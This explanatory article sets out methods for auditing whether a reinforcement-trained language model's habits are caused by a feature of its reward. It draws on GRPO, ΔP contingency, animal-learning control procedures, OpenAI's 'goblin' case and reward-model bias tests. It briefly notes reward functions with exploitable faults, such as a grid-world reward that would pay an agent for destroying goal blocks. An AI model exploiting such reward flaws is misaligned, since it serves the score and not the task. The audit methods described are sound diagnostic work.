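# Testing whether a reinforcement-trained agent's behaviour depends on a suspected feature of its reward

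## What a reward contingency is and what an audit asks

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called the agent, by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. The agent's policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. In a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, such as a full answer to a mathematics problem, and its reward is its numerical score.

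Reinforcement training often leaves agents with habits that nobody asked for. A habit may have earned reward, accompanied something else that did, or developed for reasons unrelated to the reward. A contingency audit tries to tell these cases apart. The auditor names a suspected feature, breaks its correlation with reward, and checks whether the behaviour persists. Contingency auditing is more a family of related methods than an established protocol. Some of the methods come from animal-learning laboratories of the 1960s and some from recent work on language models.

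### How a reward changes a policy

Some rewards are simple rules. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual one for mathematics, which gives 1 if the model's answer equals the correct answer and 0 otherwise. Many tasks have no answer key, so developers train a second neural network, called a reward model, to predict how a person or another judge would rate an answer, and they use its output as the score. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model, describes a system that uses rules for mathematics, code and logic, and reward models for general requests. An auditor can read a rule line by line, but has to test a reward model by giving it answers and examining the scores.

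The training method in many of these systems is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the policy produces a group of rollouts (64 in that paper, 16 for DeepSeek-R1), and each rollout receives a reward r. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each one:

advantage = (r − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

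Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and the rule gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the tokens in right answers more likely and the tokens in wrong answers less likely. A cap limits the size of each change, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

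Because the formula subtracts the group average, only differences in reward between answers to the same question affect training. When every answer in a group gets the same reward, the advantage is zero and the training signal disappears, as *RePO* (2025) points out. So a mannerism present in all sixteen answers gains nothing in that group, even if the reward model adds a bonus for it.

This basic form of GRPO also gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whatever it contributed to the outcome. *FIPO* (2026) contrasts this with older methods that compute a separate signal for each token. So one update raises the probability of both the sound derivation in a winning answer and a stock phrase next to it. Over many rollouts this effect should mostly cancel out, since a phrase that makes no difference to the score will appear in losing answers too. But with few samples, the phrase can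 appear more often in winning answers by chance. And if the phrase and the good answer both stem from one earlier choice, such as starting out in a careful textbook manner, rewarding the answers makes that manner more common, and the phrase with it, even though the phrase itself doesn't improve the score.

### Contingency, contiguity and ΔP

Contingency is the dependence of reward on a behaviour or feature, which means that, other things equal, reward is more likely, or less likely, with it than without it. Contiguity is closeness in time between a behaviour and a reward, whether or not one depends on the other.

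The distinction goes back to a dispute about Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that a signal such as a tone precedes an event such as a shock. The dominant American view held that pairing the two was enough. Rescorla (1967), in *Pavlovian Conditioning and Its Proper Control Procedures*, argued that it also matters what happens when the tone is absent. He defined contingency through two probabilities, that of the shock given the tone and that of the shock given no tone, and deliberately left open how to combine them. The common choice is to take the difference. For rewards, that gives

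ΔP = P(reward | feature) − P(reward | no feature)

In *Context and Time in Causal Learning*, contingency ranges from +1, a perfect positive contingency, to −1, where the outcome never occurs with the action and always occurs without it. At zero, reward is equally likely with or without the action.

Rescorla's experiments show why the second term is needed. In *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS* (CS is the conditioned stimulus, here a tone), he gave some animals shocks with equal probability whether or not the tone was on. These animals showed no fear of the tone, even though it sometimes coincided with a shock. Other animals received shocks at the same rate during the tone but none outside it, and they learned to fear it.

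ΔP measures how reward is arranged, but it does not by itself predict behaviour. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2024), in *The role of prospective contingency in the control of behavior*, trained mice on an odour that preceded water 75% of the time, with no water otherwise, so ΔP was 0.75. For one group they then added free water on trials without the odour. This made water 50% likely on those trials and lowered ΔP to 0.25, and the mice licked less in anticipation when they smelled the odour. Another group got the same extra water, but a different odour preceded it. ΔP for the first odour was again 0.25, yet licking did not decline. An auditor should not expect ΔP alone to predict a trained model's behaviour either.

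Some psychologists doubt that contingency is needed. López-Tolsa and Pellón (2025), in *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior*, hold that proximity to a reward is enough to bring a behaviour under its control. They treat contingency as an arrangement that keeps certain behaviours close to the reward. Their view has roots in Skinner's report of pigeons that developed odd routines while food arrived on a timer. It fits basic GRPO poorly, because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit. Within a rollout, a token's credit depends on being in the same rollout as whatever earned the score, regardless of how close in time the two are.

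### A feature that predicts reward without earning it

In the animal experiments, the experimenter set both probabilities, so a positive ΔP meant that the outcome depended on the signal. An auditor can't conclude this from a positive ΔP in rollouts, because the agent's actions determined where the feature appeared, and that may have been mostly where reward was likely anyway.

In an invented case of 2,000 rollouts, the candidate feature (the property under suspicion) is the phrase "as expected". The phrase appears in 800 rollouts, of which 560 (70%) receive reward. Of the 1,200 rollouts without it, 480 (40%) receive reward. The difference between the two rates, ΔP, is 0.30. With samples this large, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't by itself show that the reward favours the phrase.

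Now sort the answers by quality, judged separately from the reward.

| | Good answers | Of these, with reward | Bad answers | Of these, with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase present | 600 | 540 (90%) | 200 | 20 (10%) |
| Phrase absent | 450 | 405 (90%) | 750 | 75 (10%) |

ΔP is zero among both good and bad answers, so the phrase itself does not raise the reward. It predicts reward overall only because answers with the phrase are more often good (75%, against 37.5% of the others). Multiplying that difference of 0.375 by 0.80, the difference in reward rate between good and bad answers, gives 0.30, which is the whole of the original ΔP.

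*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes the same problem in a learned reward function. For example, a system might learn what to reward by watching people drive. An indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever the driver brakes, and the system learns to reward braking when the indicator is on. The light is on in every example of good braking, but drivers don't brake because of it.

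Sorting by quality accounts only for the differences that the auditor thought to measure, so question difficulty or answer length could still affect the comparison. It also misleads if the feature itself improves the answer. Suppose the feature were checking the arithmetic instead of using a stock phrase. Checking might earn reward legitimately by turning bad answers into good ones, yet the table could look the same, because comparing good answers only with good answers removes the benefit of checking. Counting rollouts can't settle this, so someone has to change the feature and observe the effect.

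### Four questions that are easy to confuse

"Is the model doing this because of the reward?" runs together at least four questions, and each calls for its own experiment.

| Question | Test | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for the feature? | Reward test | Scores pairs of outputs that differ only in the feature |
| Did that payment produce the behaviour? | Retraining test, from the start | Repeats training with a reward that the feature no longer predicts |
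| Does the trained agent now rely on the feature? | Frozen-policy test | Runs the agent, without further training, in situations where the old correlation is broken |
| Would the behaviour survive if payment stopped? | Retraining test, continued | Trains the finished agent further without the payment and tracks the behaviour |

The answers can differ for the same agent. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward function for a small grid world in which the agent should walk to a goal block. The function gave a high score whenever no goal block was visible, which coincided with the agent standing on the goal and covering it. When the researchers deleted the block, the score was still close to 1. This is a serious fault by any test of the reward, but policies trained on the function did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, even in a version of the world with two goals. They add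 that the fault would be disastrous if the world contained an object that could destroy the goal blocks, because the function would reward the agent for going straight to it.

Training can also change behaviour without rewarding the change. Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its accuracy on a well-known mathematics benchmark rose noticeably. They trace the gain to benchmark problems that the model had memorised before reinforcement learning began. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards did not reliably improve accuracy. An auditor who saw only the rising benchmark score would probably have credited the reward for the gain.

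A habit can also spread beyond the setting in which it was rewarded. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which training rewarded the use of creature words under one personality setting, and the habit spread to answers without that setting.

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a habit whose origin is less certain. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained by reinforcement learning alone, the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in the model's reasoning. The reward covered only correct answers and a required format. Pausing to reconsider may have made more answers correct, in which case the reward reinforced it indirectly, or the word may have come along with longer reasoning and had no effect. The rise in frequency is consistent with both explanations. For the later DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language, to stop the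 model from mixing English and Chinese. Because this formula rewards use of the target language directly, the first of the four questions can be answered without an experiment.

### Cues and output features

How an auditor breaks a correlation depends on whether the feature comes before the agent's response or is part of it. B. F. Skinner divided a learning situation into three terms, which *Machine Psychology* lists as a discriminative stimulus (the signal that comes before the response), a response and a consequence. A cue belongs to the discriminative stimulus and is a feature of the input or situation, such as a tag in a prompt or the position of an object in a game. An output feature belongs to the response, such as the length of an answer, a favourite word or a habit of apologising.

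Cues are easier to test because the auditor controls the input. She can put the tag on a random half of the prompts, or move the object, and watch what the agent does. Output features are harder because the agent produces them. She can edit finished answers and have them scored again, compare answers that differ only in the feature, or change the reward so that the feature no longer predicts it. Edits can change more than the feature, since deleting a sentence to shorten an answer may also delete the step that made it correct.

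DeepSeek did both kinds of decorrelation while preparing data for its helpfulness reward model. It used another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, to judge pairs of answers, and such judges can favour whichever answer comes first. Position is a cue, so the developers randomised it. They had each pair judged four times, randomly assigning the answers to positions A and B each time, and averaged the verdicts. Length is an output feature, which shuffling cannot remove, so they selected data in which preferred and rejected answers had comparable lengths overall. That removes one reason the reward model might score long answers higher. A reward test is still needed to check whether length affects the finished model's scores.

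Whether a feature counts as an input or an output depends on which system the audit examines. Length is an output feature for the agent that writes the answer, but it is part of the input for the reward model that reads the answer, so an auditor can vary it like any other cue.

### The steps of an audit

For the 2,000 rollouts an audit might run as follows.

1. Name the feature precisely enough to count it, and do so before looking at the scores. "The answer contains the words 'as expected'" will do. "The answer sounds smug" will not, unless someone first turns it into a rule that two people would apply alike.
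2. Measure the correlation, first across all rollouts and then within each question. The second figure matters more under GRPO, which compares answers only with others to the same question. If the phrase is common on easy questions and rare on hard ones, it can show a large ΔP overall and still give the training nothing to reinforce.
3. Break the correlation. For the phrase, the cheapest way is a reward test: delete it where it occurs, insert it where it doesn't, and score everything again.
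4. Compare with a control that keeps as much as possible the same except the contingency, which was Rescorla's criterion for a sound one. Any edit may disturb a reward model, so inserting some other harmless phrase of the same length shows how much of a change in score comes from editing as such. In a retraining test the control is a second run with the original reward, because two runs of the same training can differ by chance.
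5. Interpret the result as an answer to the question that the test was able to ask. If the scores stay put when the phrase comes and goes, the reward does not pay for the phrase directly. The phrase may still have spread during training along with the careful manner that produced the good answers, and in that case taking the phrase out of the reward would change nothing, because it was never there.

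## Control conditions borrowed from operant conditioning

The control in step 4 has a long history in operant conditioning, the study of how the consequences of a behaviour change how often it occurs. In the basic experiment, a hungry rat receives a food pellet whenever it presses a lever, and the experimenter counts the presses. An increase in pressing does not by itself show that the rat presses because pressing brings food, since receiving food can change its behaviour in other ways. Thompson and Iwata (2005), in *A Review of Reinforcement Control Procedures*, therefore require a comparison between response rates under the contingency (here, food for pressing) and those in a second condition that controls for such influences.

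### What else a reward can do

Food may simply arouse the rat. An aroused rat moves around more, and in a small box it will hit the lever more often whether or not pressing delivers food.

Food can also elicit a behaviour directly. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) describes autoshaping, which Brown and Jenkins demonstrated with pigeons. Lighting a key shortly before food arrived was enough to make the birds peck it, although the food came whether they pecked or not. Williams and Williams then arranged for a peck to cancel the food, and the pigeons kept pecking. An observer who did not know about this arrangement would probably have concluded that the food was reinforcing the pecks.

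The contingency may still have affected the birds. *The role of the response-reinforcer contingency in negative automaintenance* (1972) describes an experiment in which eight pigeons had two lit keys. One key gave grain only if the bird did not peck it, and the other gave grain regardless. The birds shifted away from the first key. With a single key, elicited pecking hides the effect of the contingency, so a second key is needed to show it.

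Rewards guide behaviour as well as strengthening it, according to a review of choice experiments whose abstract appears on Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research on behaviour. A pellet might signal, for example, that the lever is now working or that more food is likely in the same place. The rat then presses more after a pellet because of what the pellet predicts, even if the pellet did not strengthen the press before it.

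### The control conditions

The simplest control is extinction, which Lerman and Iwata (1996), in *Developing a technology for the use of operant extinction in clinical settings*, define as ending the contingency that maintains a response. Usually the experimenter stops delivering food and keeps the box, the lever and the animal's hunger the same. This removes the contingency, but also any arousal, elicitation and signalling that came with the food. If pressing declines, the experimenter can conclude that the food mattered, but not whether the decline came from losing the contingency or one of these other effects.

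Noncontingent delivery keeps the food and removes only the dependence. On a fixed-time schedule a pellet arrives every 30 seconds, say, whatever the rat does. On a variable-time schedule the intervals vary around an average, so the rat can't anticipate the pellet as easily. This comes closer to isolating the contingency, but it has three weaknesses:

- A free pellet will sometimes follow a press by accident. If pressing continues, accidental pairings might be maintaining it, although Ingvarsson and Fernandez judge that such effects are rare and fleeting.
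- Free food satisfies hunger. Behaviorist Book Club summarises a study that tried to separate this satiation from extinction in three people with developmental disabilities, whose self-injury or aggression social rewards maintained. The site's advice is to end a session of free rewards with a few minutes of no reward at all. If the person was merely satiated, the behaviour should come back. If the behaviour had lost its link with the reward, it should stay low.
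- Free food can evoke other behaviour, such as waiting around the food hopper, which leaves less time for pressing. Ingvarsson and Fernandez think that this may explain part of the decline that researchers usually attribute to the missing contingency.

A third control, which behaviour analysts call differential reinforcement of other behaviour, rewards omission. The rat gets food only after going a set time without pressing. This contingency is negative, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the original, positive one. Suppose a rat presses 30 times a minute when food depends on pressing, 12 times when food is free and 4 times when food depends on not pressing. The original contingency seems to add 18 presses a minute when compared with free food and 26 when compared with omission. The extra 8 come from the negative contingency that the control introduced. A 1971 rat experiment, *Differential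 reinforcement of other behavior (DRO)*, is consistent with this, since omission suppressed pressing faster than the same amount of free food did.

Thompson, Iwata and colleagues (2003) compared all three procedures in *The Effects of Extinction, Noncontingent Reinforcement, and Differential Reinforcement of Other Behavior*. Extinction generally produced the fastest and most consistent decline in behaviour, with few bad side effects. This is a good reason to use extinction to test whether the reward matters at all, but a weaker reason to use it to test whether the contingency matters, because some of its speed may come from removing things other than the contingency.

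The experimenter also has to decide when to switch between conditions. In a reversal design, or ABAB, one subject goes through a control phase (A) and a phase with the contingency (B), then repeats both. *Placebo Groups in Research on the Effectiveness of ABA Therapeutic Techniques* describes the principle behind such designs: each individual acts as his or her own control, and a finding counts as reliable if it replicates. A single change in behaviour could be due to a new cage or a change in the weather, but behaviour is much less likely to rise and fall with the contingency several times by chance. However, some learning doesn't reverse. A child who learned to ride a bicycle for sweets will not forget how when the sweets stop. So if a behaviour survives the return to phase A, either the reward never caused it or the reward caused it and it persisted after the reward was removed.

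A multiple-baseline design avoids the reversal by starting the reward at different times. An experimenter might begin rewarding one child in week 2, a second in week 4 and a third in week 6. If each child improves only when their own reward begins, a new teacher who arrived in week 2 can't explain all three improvements. The same design works across several behaviours of one child, or several settings, but then the effect of rewarding one can spread to the others. If rewards for arithmetic also improve reading, reading will improve before it is rewarded, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the rewards did nothing.

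In yoking, one rat earns pellets by pressing a lever, and its partner in another box receives a pellet whenever the first rat does, regardless of what the partner is doing. The number and timing of pellets are therefore the same for both rats, but only the first rat's pellets depend on its own behaviour. Yoking has a flaw that is hard to spot, although it looks like the ideal control.

An auditor can set up a counterpart to each of these conditions for an agent in training. In the table below, the bonus is the part of the reward that she suspects rewards a feature. GRPO uses only differences within a group, so a bonus added to every rollout would have no effect, and she has to assign it at random instead. To copy extinction, she has to remove the bonus and keep the rest of the reward, because setting every score to zero would leave no training signal.

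| Control | What stays the same | What changes | Counterpart in agent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | The task and the situation | The behaviour earns nothing, and total reward falls | Remove the bonus and continue training on the rest of the reward |
| Noncontingent delivery | The average rate of reward | Reward no longer depends on the behaviour | Give the bonus to randomly chosen rollouts at the old average rate |
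| Reward for omission | The chance to earn reward | The behaviour now costs reward | Give the bonus only to rollouts without the feature |
| Reversal (ABAB) | The subject | The contingency is on or off in successive phases | Switch the bonus on and off within one training run |
| Multiple baseline | The procedure | The starting time | Introduce bonuses for several features, or in several runs, at different steps |
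| Yoking | The number and timing of rewards | Only one partner's rewards depend on its behaviour | Score a second copy's rollouts with the rewards that the first copy earned |

### Adding free rewards

Contingency degradation keeps the earned rewards and adds free ones until reward is as likely without the response as with it. This is hard to arrange when an animal can press whenever it likes. If the experimenter gives a rat free water from time to time, the chance of water without a press depends partly on how the rat spaces its presses, so the contingency changes as the behaviour changes.

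Hammond (1980), in *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, solved this by setting two probabilities of water for each second, one if the rat had pressed and another if it hadn't. If, for example, the first is 0.05 and the second is 0, the difference between them, ΔP, is 0.05 whether the rat presses twice a minute or forty times. Raising the second probability to 0.05 brings ΔP to zero, and raising it further makes the contingency negative.

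Hammond trained 57 rats to press for water under a high positive contingency, then moved them to less positive, zero or negative ones. The rats pressed less as the contingency fell or became negative. Water was just as likely to follow closely after a press under the zero contingency as under the positive contingency before it, so Hammond concluded that extinction could not explain the decline. The decline is also a problem for the view that pairing a behaviour with reward is enough to maintain it.

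The rats may have been less thirsty, though. With the illustrative values, a rat that presses in half of all seconds gets 1.5 drops a minute while water has to be earned. Once free water is equally likely in the seconds without a press, it gets 3 drops a minute and would get just as much if it stopped pressing. Qian and colleagues faced the same problem, because their mice received twice as much water per session after the degradation. Their control was a group whose extra water followed a different odour. This group received just as much water but did not lick less for the first odour, so satiation can't explain why the other group did.

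*Personality and predisposition to form habit behaviours during instrumental conditioning in horses* divided each half-hour session into 600 three-second blocks and marked 30 of them at random for reward, in both the degraded and the intact condition. Every horse had a positive contingency with a round object and oats, and a zero contingency with a square object and pellets. Using the same pairings for all the horses made them easier to compare, but it meant that contingency varied together with the object and the food. The researchers had run a preliminary experiment on 16 other horses to check that the choice of food made no difference.

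An experimenter can also ask human participants what they think is going on. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation*, participants could press a space bar in any of 120 one-second bins per block, for rewards of 25 pence. After each of 12 blocks, they judged how far their presses had caused the rewards. The order of the last nine blocks varied systematically between participants so that no condition always came at the same point. The paper reports that the behaviour of people with the disorder did not match what they knew about the link between their actions and the outcomes. A person's correct account of a contingency is therefore poor evidence that it controls their behaviour.

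### Do animals track contingency?

Hammond's result shows that free rewards reduce responding, but not that rats compute anything like ΔP. A simpler possibility is that the box, with its smells and sounds, becomes a predictor of reward and competes with other predictors.

In 1972 Rescorla and Wagner proposed that learning depends on surprise, the difference between the reward that arrives and the reward that all the cues present together predict. Suppose water follows an odour 75% of the time, and the animal has already learned to expect water 50% of the time from the box alone. The odour only has to account for the remaining 25 percentage points. In this simple case the odour's associative strength ends up equal to ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, although the animal never compared them and learned only from what was present when water came or failed to come.

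The two accounts differ when another odour announces the extra water. ΔP for the first odour is still 0.25. Under cue competition, however, the new odour becomes the predictor of the extra water, the box predicts little, and the first odour keeps most of its strength. This matches what the mice did. Qian and colleagues also recorded activity in the mice's dopamine neurons. Like the licking, the neurons' response to the first odour fell when the extra water was unannounced and held steady when it was announced.

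They explain both with temporal-difference (TD) learning, an algorithm from reinforcement learning that applies the idea of surprise at every moment. It assigns a value V to each state, which is the total future reward it expects from there, with later rewards counting for less. The error at time t is

δ(t) = r(t) + γV(next state) − V(current state)

where r is the reward and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount on later rewards. No water arrives at the moment of the odour, so the error there is just the rise in value that the odour brings. If value goes from 0.10 to 0.75 (taking γ as 1), the error is 0.65. If free water has already lifted the value of waiting to 0.45, the same odour produces an error of only 0.30.

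Whether this also explains the announced water depends on how the model represents the time between trials. Qian and colleagues found that a model with no representation of that time predicts no decline in either group, while one that treats it as a long chain of steps since the last odour predicts a decline in both. They needed a different representation to fit the data. A critic could object that a theory with this much freedom will fit almost anything, but they point out that recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one moment to the next, developed similar representations when trained with TD learning. The mice's results also count against ANCCR, a rival model in which animals look backward from a reward to estimate how often the cue preceded it, because only one group licked less even though the first odour preceded half of all rewards in both.

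These mice didn't have to do anything to get water, so the experiment is weaker evidence about Hammond's lever-pressing rats than about learning from cues. The dispute is also partly about terminology, since Qian and colleagues suggest that the TD error could serve as a measure of contingency.

In GRPO, the group average plays a role similar to the value of waiting. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts have the feature and score 1, and the other 8 score 0. Each rollout with the feature then has an advantage of +1. If 4 of the other 8 also score 1, ΔP falls by half, from 1 to 0.5, but the advantage of the rollouts with the feature falls only to about 0.58, because the standard deviation shrinks too. A partial degradation can therefore leave more training pressure than the change in ΔP suggests, so an auditor who wants to remove the pressure should reduce ΔP to zero.

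### Finding out which reward matters

So far the experimenter has known what the reward was, because she supplied it. When a child bangs his head, a clinician does not know at first what is rewarding the behaviour. Adults may rush over each time, or they may call off a lesson, and either response could be keeping the behaviour going.

Functional analysis tests which reward maintains a child's problem behaviour by arranging the possible rewards one at a time. In the standard version, which Iwata, Dorsey and colleagues published in 1982, an adult gives the child attention only after the problem behaviour in one condition, and a break from a task only after the behaviour in another. In a third, the child is alone, so nobody can respond. The control is a play session with toys, free attention and no demands. If head banging is frequent in the task condition and rare in the others, the breaks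 are probably reinforcing it. If it is frequent even when the child is alone, no social reward can be responsible.

Iwata (2016), in *Problem Behavior Maintained by Automatic Reinforcement*, discusses explanations for behaviour with no apparent reward. One is intrinsic motivation. The behavioural explanation, automatic reinforcement, is that some behaviour produces its own rewarding consequences, such as a sensation. The two are hard to tell apart by experiment because an experimenter can't easily withhold a sensation without interfering with the behaviour.

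Iwata and colleagues (1994), in *What makes extinction work*, showed why it matters to identify the reward behind a behaviour. They studied three children with developmental disabilities who banged their heads. The behaviour was maintained by attention from adults in the first child, by escape from educational tasks in the second, and seemingly by self-stimulation in the third. The researchers devised a form of extinction for each reward and tried at least two forms on each child. Head banging declined only when the procedure withheld the reward that had been maintaining it. The sample was small, but the researchers could compare each child's responses to different forms of extinction, and the pattern held for all three rewards.

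An auditor could therefore misread a negative result. Suppose a language model apologises constantly and its reward includes a score for politeness. The auditor removes that score, continues training, and sees no change in the apologies. She might conclude that the habit doesn't depend on reward, but if apologies make answers longer, another part of the reward that favours long answers could be maintaining it. She could test the parts of the reward separately, removing one while keeping the others, and then remove them together in case either one alone is enough to maintain the habit.

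Hanley (2014) objects that the single control condition in a standard functional analysis differs from the test conditions in several ways at once. A play session has toys, free attention and no demands, and it offers no break for head banging, so a difference in head banging between it and the task condition may not be due to the break. He prefers a test and a control that differ in the suspected contingency. The choice of control can also matter more for some rewards than for others. In Behaviorist Book Club's summary of a comparison between three controls, rewarding the absence of the behaviour worked when the behaviour earned attention or objects but failed when it earned escape, whereas ignoring the person or leaving them alone still worked.

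### The flaw in yoking

In 1964 the psychologist Russell Church argued that yoking can produce a difference between the two groups even when the contingency has no effect. The cause is random variation between individuals, which in this design does not average out even over many pairs.

To see why, suppose that every rat presses 10 times a minute without food, and that half of the earner's presses bring a pellet. No rat learns anything about the contingency, but food arouses some of them, and in these responsive rats each pellet per minute adds one press per minute. The others don't react to food. A responsive earner settles at 20 presses a minute, because 20 presses bring 10 pellets, which add 10 presses to the original 10. With random pairing, four combinations are equally likely.

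| Earner | Partner | Pellets per minute for each | Earner's presses per minute | Partner's presses per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | Responsive | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Responsive | Unresponsive | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Unresponsive | Responsive | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Unresponsive | Unresponsive | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | | 7.5 | 15 | 13.75 |

The earners press 1.25 more times a minute than their partners, and an experimenter would mistake this difference for an effect of the contingency. It arises because the earners that respond most to food also earn the most of it, while their partners get the same amount however responsive they are. In this example, the bias equals the covariance between an earner's responsiveness and the number of pellets it earns. Testing more pairs would measure the difference more precisely but would not reduce the bias.

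A bias of this size couldn't explain a difference of ten presses, and not everyone accepts that the flaw rules out the design. But the experimenter seldom knows how much her animals differ in responsiveness, so she can't easily say how large the bias is. Variation within one animal can also bias the comparison. An earner presses most when it is alert, so it tends to get its food then, while its partner may be half asleep when it is fed at the same moment.

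Joseph Brady's "executive monkey" study, published in 1958, is a famous example of a yoked design that failed for a different reason. Brady put pairs of monkeys in restraining chairs. One monkey, the executive, could press a lever to prevent a shock that otherwise came every 20 seconds, and its partner had no control. The sessions lasted six hours, with six hours of rest between them, and one executive died after 23 days. The executives developed ulcers while their partners stayed relatively healthy. According to Gizmodo, Brady guessed that the burden of control had made the executives ill.

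Brady gave the executive role to the monkeys that responded fastest instead of assigning it at random, and fast responders may already have been more anxious and more prone to ulcers. Other researchers, among them Jay Weiss, failed to replicate the finding. Tossing a coin for each pair would have removed this selection bias, but not the error Church described, which arises even under random assignment.

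### When the subject can be copied

An auditor can start every condition from an exact copy of the same agent, which no animal experimenter can do. That removes Brady's problem, since it makes no difference which of two identical copies earns the rewards. It also removes the need for reversals. She can go back to the saved copy and train it again without the bonus, instead of switching the bonus off and hoping that the agent returns to its old state, so nothing carries over from one condition to the next.

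Copying removes the part of Church's bias that comes from initial differences between individuals. If all the rats in the example were responsive, earners and partners would both press 20 times a minute. But the copies soon diverge, because they sample different rollouts and receive the same rewards for different answers. If one copy happens to become more responsive to training and earns more reward as a result, the covariance returns. Yoking breaks the contingency only if the partner produces its own rollouts, so the auditor can't solve this by giving both copies the same random numbers as well as the same prompts. The partner would then write the same answers as the earner, and its rewards would match its behaviour.

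Arousal and satiation are less of a concern for a language model because, in ordinary GRPO, the score isn't in the text the model reads and affects the model only through the update. The score could still act as a signal if a developer wrote earlier scores into the prompt.

Copying the agent doesn't help if the auditor has withheld the wrong reward, or if the control differs from the test in more than the contingency. A hundred copies of one agent are also, in a sense, still one subject. Testing them can show precisely what the reward did to that agent, but not whether another model, or the same model trained from a different random start, would have picked up the habit.

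## Testing whether the reward pays for the feature

Training many copies of an agent is a waste if the reward never favoured the suspected habit. A reward test can check this first, because it needs only some outputs and a way to score them. The test is stronger when fewer other things vary along with the feature.

### From correlation to edited pairs

The weakest version of the test subtracts the average score of all outputs without the feature from the average score of all outputs with it. This is ΔP with scores in place of reward rates, and it has the same flaw. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) give the example of a dataset in which the very negative texts also have more typos. A reward model that gives lower scores to texts with typos would then seem to favour positive texts.

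Comparing outputs for the same task is better because it removes differences between tasks, such as difficulty. But the outputs can still differ in quality, tone and length as well as in the feature.

The strongest version edits a single output so that only the feature changes, then scores both versions. Reber and colleagues write the quantity that a perfect test of this kind would measure as an average treatment effect, a term from causal inference:

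ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

Here X is the prompt, Y(1) is an answer with the feature, Y(0) is the same answer without it, R is the score, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The data contains only one of the two answers, so someone has to write the other.

An auditor can also take the average over only the answers that originally had the feature, or only those that lacked it, and the results can differ a lot. Deleting a joke from a funny answer might lower the reward more than adding one to a serious answer raises it. An auditor who wants to know whether the reward sustains an existing habit should look at the deletions.

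Researchers tried altered inputs on reward models for games before trying them on those for text. In 2020 Michaud and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that most affect the output, to form hypotheses, and hand-made inputs to test them. In the Atari game Seaquest, the map highlighted the score display, and when the researchers removed the display, the reward model's output became far noisier. In Breakout the displayed score changes one step after the reward arrives, so it didn't help predict the reward, and the reward model relied on the ball's position instead. It is harder to change one feature of a sentence without affecting the others than to remove a score display from an image.

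### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's investigation of creature words, published on 29 April 2026, shows how much an auditor can learn by comparing outputs for the same task. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, in March 2026, and Gizmodo reports that some users complained of seeing the word in "almost every conversation".

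OpenAI then found that the word was concentrated in responses from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions told the model to be playful with language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so they averaged nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as the rest. OpenAI now knew where to look, but not whether a reward was involved, since the instructions alone might have produced the mentions.

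OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement-training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, not of output pairs as some reports state, and a dataset counts as positive however small its average difference. The smallest number of datasets that could yield 76.2% is 21, with 16 of them positive. If the words had no effect on the reward and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of 21 would be positive only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

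A bigger problem is that the outputs differed in more than whether they contained the word. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. OpenAI's account is compatible with two explanations. It says that OpenAI unknowingly gave particularly high rewards to metaphors with creatures. But it also describes a feedback loop that starts with a reward for playful style, where some of the rewarded examples contained the tic. In that case, the goblins may have been reinforced only because they appeared in playful answers.

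An auditor could tell these apart by scoring three versions of an answer that are identical except for one sentence, as in this invented example.

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original | A little goblin in the cache keeps serving yesterday's prices. |
| Playful, without a creature | A forgetful librarian in the cache keeps serving yesterday's prices. |
| Plain | The cache keeps serving yesterday's prices. |

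If the sentence with the librarian scores as high as the one with the goblin, and the plain sentence scores lower, the reward favours playful images in general. If the librarian sentence scores as low as the plain one, the reward favours goblins specifically. A developer who wanted to keep the personality but remove the goblins would need to know which is true. OpenAI may not have needed to, because it removed the whole reward signal.

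*Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a test closer to this design, for a reward model suspected of favouring answers that contain the word "AI". For each of 1,000 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini wrote two answers with similar content, one with the word and one without. The answers with "AI" scored 5.84 on average and the others 5.23, and the answer with "AI" scored higher in 76.9% of pairs. The two answers could still have differed in other ways, because GPT-4.1-mini generated both instead of editing one. But four outside reward models gave the answers with "AI" lower average scores, so the suspected model probably wasn't favouring them just because they were better written.

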